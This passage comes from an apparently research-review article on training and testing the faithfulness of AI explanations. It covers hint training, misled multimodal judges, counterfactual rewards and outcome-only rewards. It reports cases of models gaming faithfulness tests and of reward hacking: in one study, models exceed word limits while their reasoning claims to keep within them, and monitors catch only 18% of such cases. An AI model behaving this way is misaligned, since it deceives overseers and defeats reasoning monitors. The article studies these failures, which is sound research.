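| Trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Preference was a poor guide to usefulness, as it had sometimes been for critiques. People preferred the preference-trained hints to the commercial models' hints in 62.2% of comparisons, but the preference-trained hints did little to improve their decisions. A model was also a poor substitute for a human reader. It judged 76.4% of posts correctly with the original hints, probably because it could already recognise AI writing without help.

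The method also worked on a second task. People guessing whether a congressional speech came from a Democrat or a Republican were right 61.7% of the time with trained hints and 50.7% of the time without hints.

Training showed some sign of having exploited the simulated reader, which predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with the hints trained against it. Their unadjusted accuracy was 63.7%. For the other three sets of trained hints, the simulated reader's predictions were accurate or too low.

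### A verdict in other words

In one AI-written post, a supposed student asks for help building a computer processor and insists that nobody should do the project for them. The hints trained on human decisions call this a "carefully balanced" disclaimer. The hints trained on a model's decisions quote the same passage as a sign of clear boundaries about academic integrity, next to hints about emotional phrases and casual filler words. Neither description is false, but the first suggests that a machine wrote the post, while the second suggests that a worried student did.

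Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the hints by which kind of author they suggested. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the explanations trained on human decisions pointed towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every alternative. In the first round of data, people had recognised 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints pointed towards AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a person. If this slant were all that mattered, people reading the trained hints should recognise

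0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% ≈ 60.1%

of AI-written posts. The actual figure was 60.8%. The posts and the writers of the hints differed between the two rounds, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the hints helped with AI-written posts mainly by telling readers which way to lean, and that the particular features they named mattered much less.

This supports the claim that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, at least when "useful" means that it improves decisions on average. Unlike rewards for persuasion, this reward also gives a low score to hints that lead the reader to the wrong answer.

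However, people often want an explanation so that they can catch the model's mistakes, and slanted hints are least helpful for that. People given misleading hints recognised 37.3% of AI-written posts, while another group given no hints recognised 45.4%. Readers who want only the right answer could get it more directly from the model that Shu and colleagues trained to give correct verdicts. It judged 85.6% of posts correctly, so anyone who copied its verdicts would have beaten readers of the best hints by more than 20 percentage points.

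The experiment measured people's decisions, so it can't show whether the hints name the features that led the model to its view of the author. A follow-up could test how much the hints' content matters by keeping each hint's slant but replacing the feature it names with one that didn't influence the model. If people then decided just as well, the hints would be helping by indirectly conveying the model's verdict.

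### Plausible support for wrong answers

Models normally write explanations to support whatever answer they have given, right or wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such explanations affected 14 models acting as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The 180 questions concerned charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right.

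The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed only the text that came with it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain justification, the reasoning that had led to the answer, and arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives averages for the 14 judges.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 points |
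| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 points |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 points |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 points |

An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion did. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points because they also accepted more right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the change.

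To separate a judge's willingness to accept answers from its ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues calculated

discriminability = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Explanations written to support a given answer changed the judges' average discriminability by less than 0.1, which could be chance, but made them clearly more willing to accept any answer. Applying the same formula to the results of Shu and colleagues gives about 0 for people without hints and 0.7 for people with the hints trained on human decisions, so those hints helped people tell the two kinds of post apart.

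The last column, which would be an actor's reward for being right, barely changed. But adding a plain justification raised a judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer from 57.6% to 70.3%, so an actor trained on these verdicts would learn to add a justification whether or not its answer was correct.

Two controls suggest that the judges responded to the content of the explanations. Generic text with no specific support made them slightly more likely to reject answers, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much more likely to do so. Across the 41 techniques, how persuasive a text sounded did not correlate with how much it misled the judges.

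Seeing an explanation lowered open models' rejection of wrong answers by about 20 percentage points but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Being able to answer the question protected judges only partly. On 70 easy questions, the judges got 93.2% right by themselves, but persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of planted wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question first, helped on average but not in every case. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

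### Changing one word in the question

Since readers can be easily misled, other researchers have looked for a reward that doesn't depend on what readers believe. The usual method is a counterfactual test, in which an experimenter changes the question slightly and checks whether the answer changes.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to choose whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the experimenter adds one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stays late. Nothing else changed, so the added word must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the secrecy. If the model instead writes that ambitious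 people often take over important reports, that may be plausible, but it leaves out what changed the answer.

If the answer had stayed the same, the added word would not have affected the choice, and citing it as a reason would be unfaithful. Cheah and colleagues turn this into a reward:

| | Explanation mentions the added word | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 1 | 0 |
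| Answer stayed the same | 0 | 1 |

They balanced the data so that the answer changed in half the examples. A model that always mentions the word, or never does, therefore earns only half the possible reward. They measure faithfulness over a set of questions by the correlation between a change of answer and a mention of the word. For two yes-or-no variables, this is the same as the MCC that Kenton and colleagues used for debate judges.

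*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different counterfactual test. One model predicts how another will answer altered versions of a question, with and without that model's explanation. The explanation's score is how much it improves those predictions. This test also depends on a reader's decision, but the reader predicts the model's behaviour instead of the correct answer. An explanation that reveals the correct answer but not how the model decides would score low.

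### Training models to pass

Cheah and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, using two kinds of change, a random word such as "secretly" and a hint such as a teacher's opinion about the answer. They used GRPO to train only the explanations, with the model's answer already in place.

Before training, whether the models mentioned a change had almost no relation to its influence on them. After training, the correlation rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on test questions with random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on those with hints. The paper reports the same two figures for hints in a separate experiment that trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the change had affected them, so one pair may be a copying error.

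In that separate experiment, the models became much better at recognising what had changed their answers, but they still left it out of their explanations. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained had a similar gap between recognising fabrications and avoiding them.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to a new kind of change. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints, but training on hints did not help with random words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. The models therefore seem to have learned mainly when to disclose the type of influence they were trained on.

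Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found broader transfer with simpler explanations. Their models, two sizes of Tulu-2, classified short texts and then named the word that had mattered most. To build training examples, the researchers hid each word in turn and calculated

influence of a word = probability of the model's answer with the word − probability with the word hidden

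The most influential word became the target explanation. From the same word they also built examples of two other styles, one in which the model blanks out the important word and one in which it rewrites the text so that its own answer changes. An explanation passed if editing the text as it indicated changed the model's answer.

Training raised the share of explanations that passed the faithfulness tests in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For messages expressing positive or negative feelings, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14% to 26% when it named words and from 30% to 60% when it rewrote the messages. Learning one style usually helped with the others. Training on the correct labels alone did not reliably improve the pass rate.

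*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain why a reward model, which scores answers without giving reasons, scored one answer higher than another. An explanation might be that the reward model favors answers with clearly ordered steps. To test it, a rewriting model adds ordered steps to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers then train the explainer with DPO on pairs of passing and failing explanations.

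| Reward model explained | GPT-4o's explanations that pass | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

These figures are for an explainer based on Qwen3-4B. Larger explainers scored at most 48.4% on any of the three reward models, so most explanations still failed in at least one direction.

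### Passing without being faithful

Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways their models might be gaming the test. The first was writing shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention a word that had no influence. Explanations did get shorter, especially those that left out the added word. The second was copying large parts of the question to ensure the added word appeared, but they found no significant increase in this.

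Unfaithful explanations can pass their test and earn the full reward in two other ways. The test looks for forms of the added word, so "Jordan, who secretly stayed late, is ambitious" counts as a mention even though it gives ambition as the reason. It also checks only one influence per question, so a model can disclose that influence and invent the rest of its explanation.

Before training, the researchers recorded which changes affected the model's answers, but they did not update these records as the model changed. A word that once switched the answer may no longer do so. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old records. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the original model's decisions or the trained model's. If it used the original's, the explanations could pass without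 describing the model that wrote them.

A model may pass Doi and colleagues' test by guessing. Asked why it called "I hate waking up early" negative, it can name "hate" without any knowledge of its own processing, because any reader would. The trained model named emotional words for messages about feelings and names such as "Google" for news topics. The researchers took this as a sign that it did not rely on one fixed trick, but sensible guesses would vary between tasks in the same way. A better check would test whether another model, shown only the text and the answer, could name the influential word just as often.

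Their test can also fail a faithful explanation. If someone writes "I hate this awful phone", hiding "hate" leaves "awful", and the model may still answer "negative" even if "hate" mattered most. The explanations the researchers built from measured influence passed only 30% to 44% of the time on such messages. A reward based on this test would therefore penalise many explanations that correctly name the most influential word.

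*RewardExplainer* relies on larger edits, which makes it harder to change only the intended feature. Adding the word "secretly" changes very little else, but giving an answer a friendlier tone can also change its length and vocabulary. An explanation can also pass because the reward model generally gives higher scores to answers with a certain feature, even if something else decided the particular comparison. He and colleagues evaluated their explainer on new pairs of answers with a different rewriting model, which reduces the risk that it had learned patterns specific to one rewriting model, but the test was otherwise the same as in training.

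The researchers also found evidence outside that test that at least some of the explanations identified real weaknesses in the reward models. The explanations pointed to features that seemed unrelated to quality, such as padding, prestigious language and precise-looking uncertainty. The researchers wrote bad answers containing these features and trained the reward models to score them below good ones. On a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The advantage over ordinary data was 2.5 points for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork.

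### Reasoning rewarded only for the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. Readers may treat the reasoning as an explanation, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it is one. Doi and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) among studies suggesting that models trained this way report what influenced them more faithfully than other models do, though still imperfectly.

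Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that the effect depends heavily on the task. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of the models' reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether another model would infer the same answer from it, with and without seeing the question.

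With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about equally well. For instance, in a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Training did not reward preserving the reasoning on such tasks, because the model didn't need it.

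*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning often made the reasoning of models that work with images less faithful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding only answers made unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers more common in small models. It mainly studied questions answered from a supplied text, where "unfaithful" usually means unsupported by that text, so its result is closer to a finding about accuracy.

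The reasoning can be more misleading when the reward is wrong. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) asked models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long while still reasoning about how to stay within the limit. Across this and two other tasks, models trained on flawed rewards showed the wrongly rewarded behavior 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on the intended reward. A monitor that read the reasoning caught only 18% of these cases on average.

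To address this, Yan and Hewitt had a model infer what the reward favored from a sample of scored answers, then added that description to the prompt during training. This improved detection by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The models then openly discussed the flawed reward in their reasoning, perhaps partly because the prompt now described it.

Yu and colleagues instead added one of their two measures to the reward for a correct answer:

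reward = score of the answer + causal importance or sufficiency of the reasoning

A model could game causal importance by writing filler and revealing its answer only in the last line, or game sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning. To check for repetition, the researchers removed every restatement of the question and found that sufficiency had still improved. Training on one measure also generally raised the other, which is evidence against the use of filler, because filler would not help another model infer the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward.

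A similar idea worked less well in the study of models that work with images. When the researchers gave credit only for correct answers supported by consistent reasoning, training collapsed onto shortcuts, and the model did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid. They conclude that such a reward needs a starting model that can already make this distinction. Yu and colleagues found a related limit. Their added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on puzzles the model could hardly solve to begin with.
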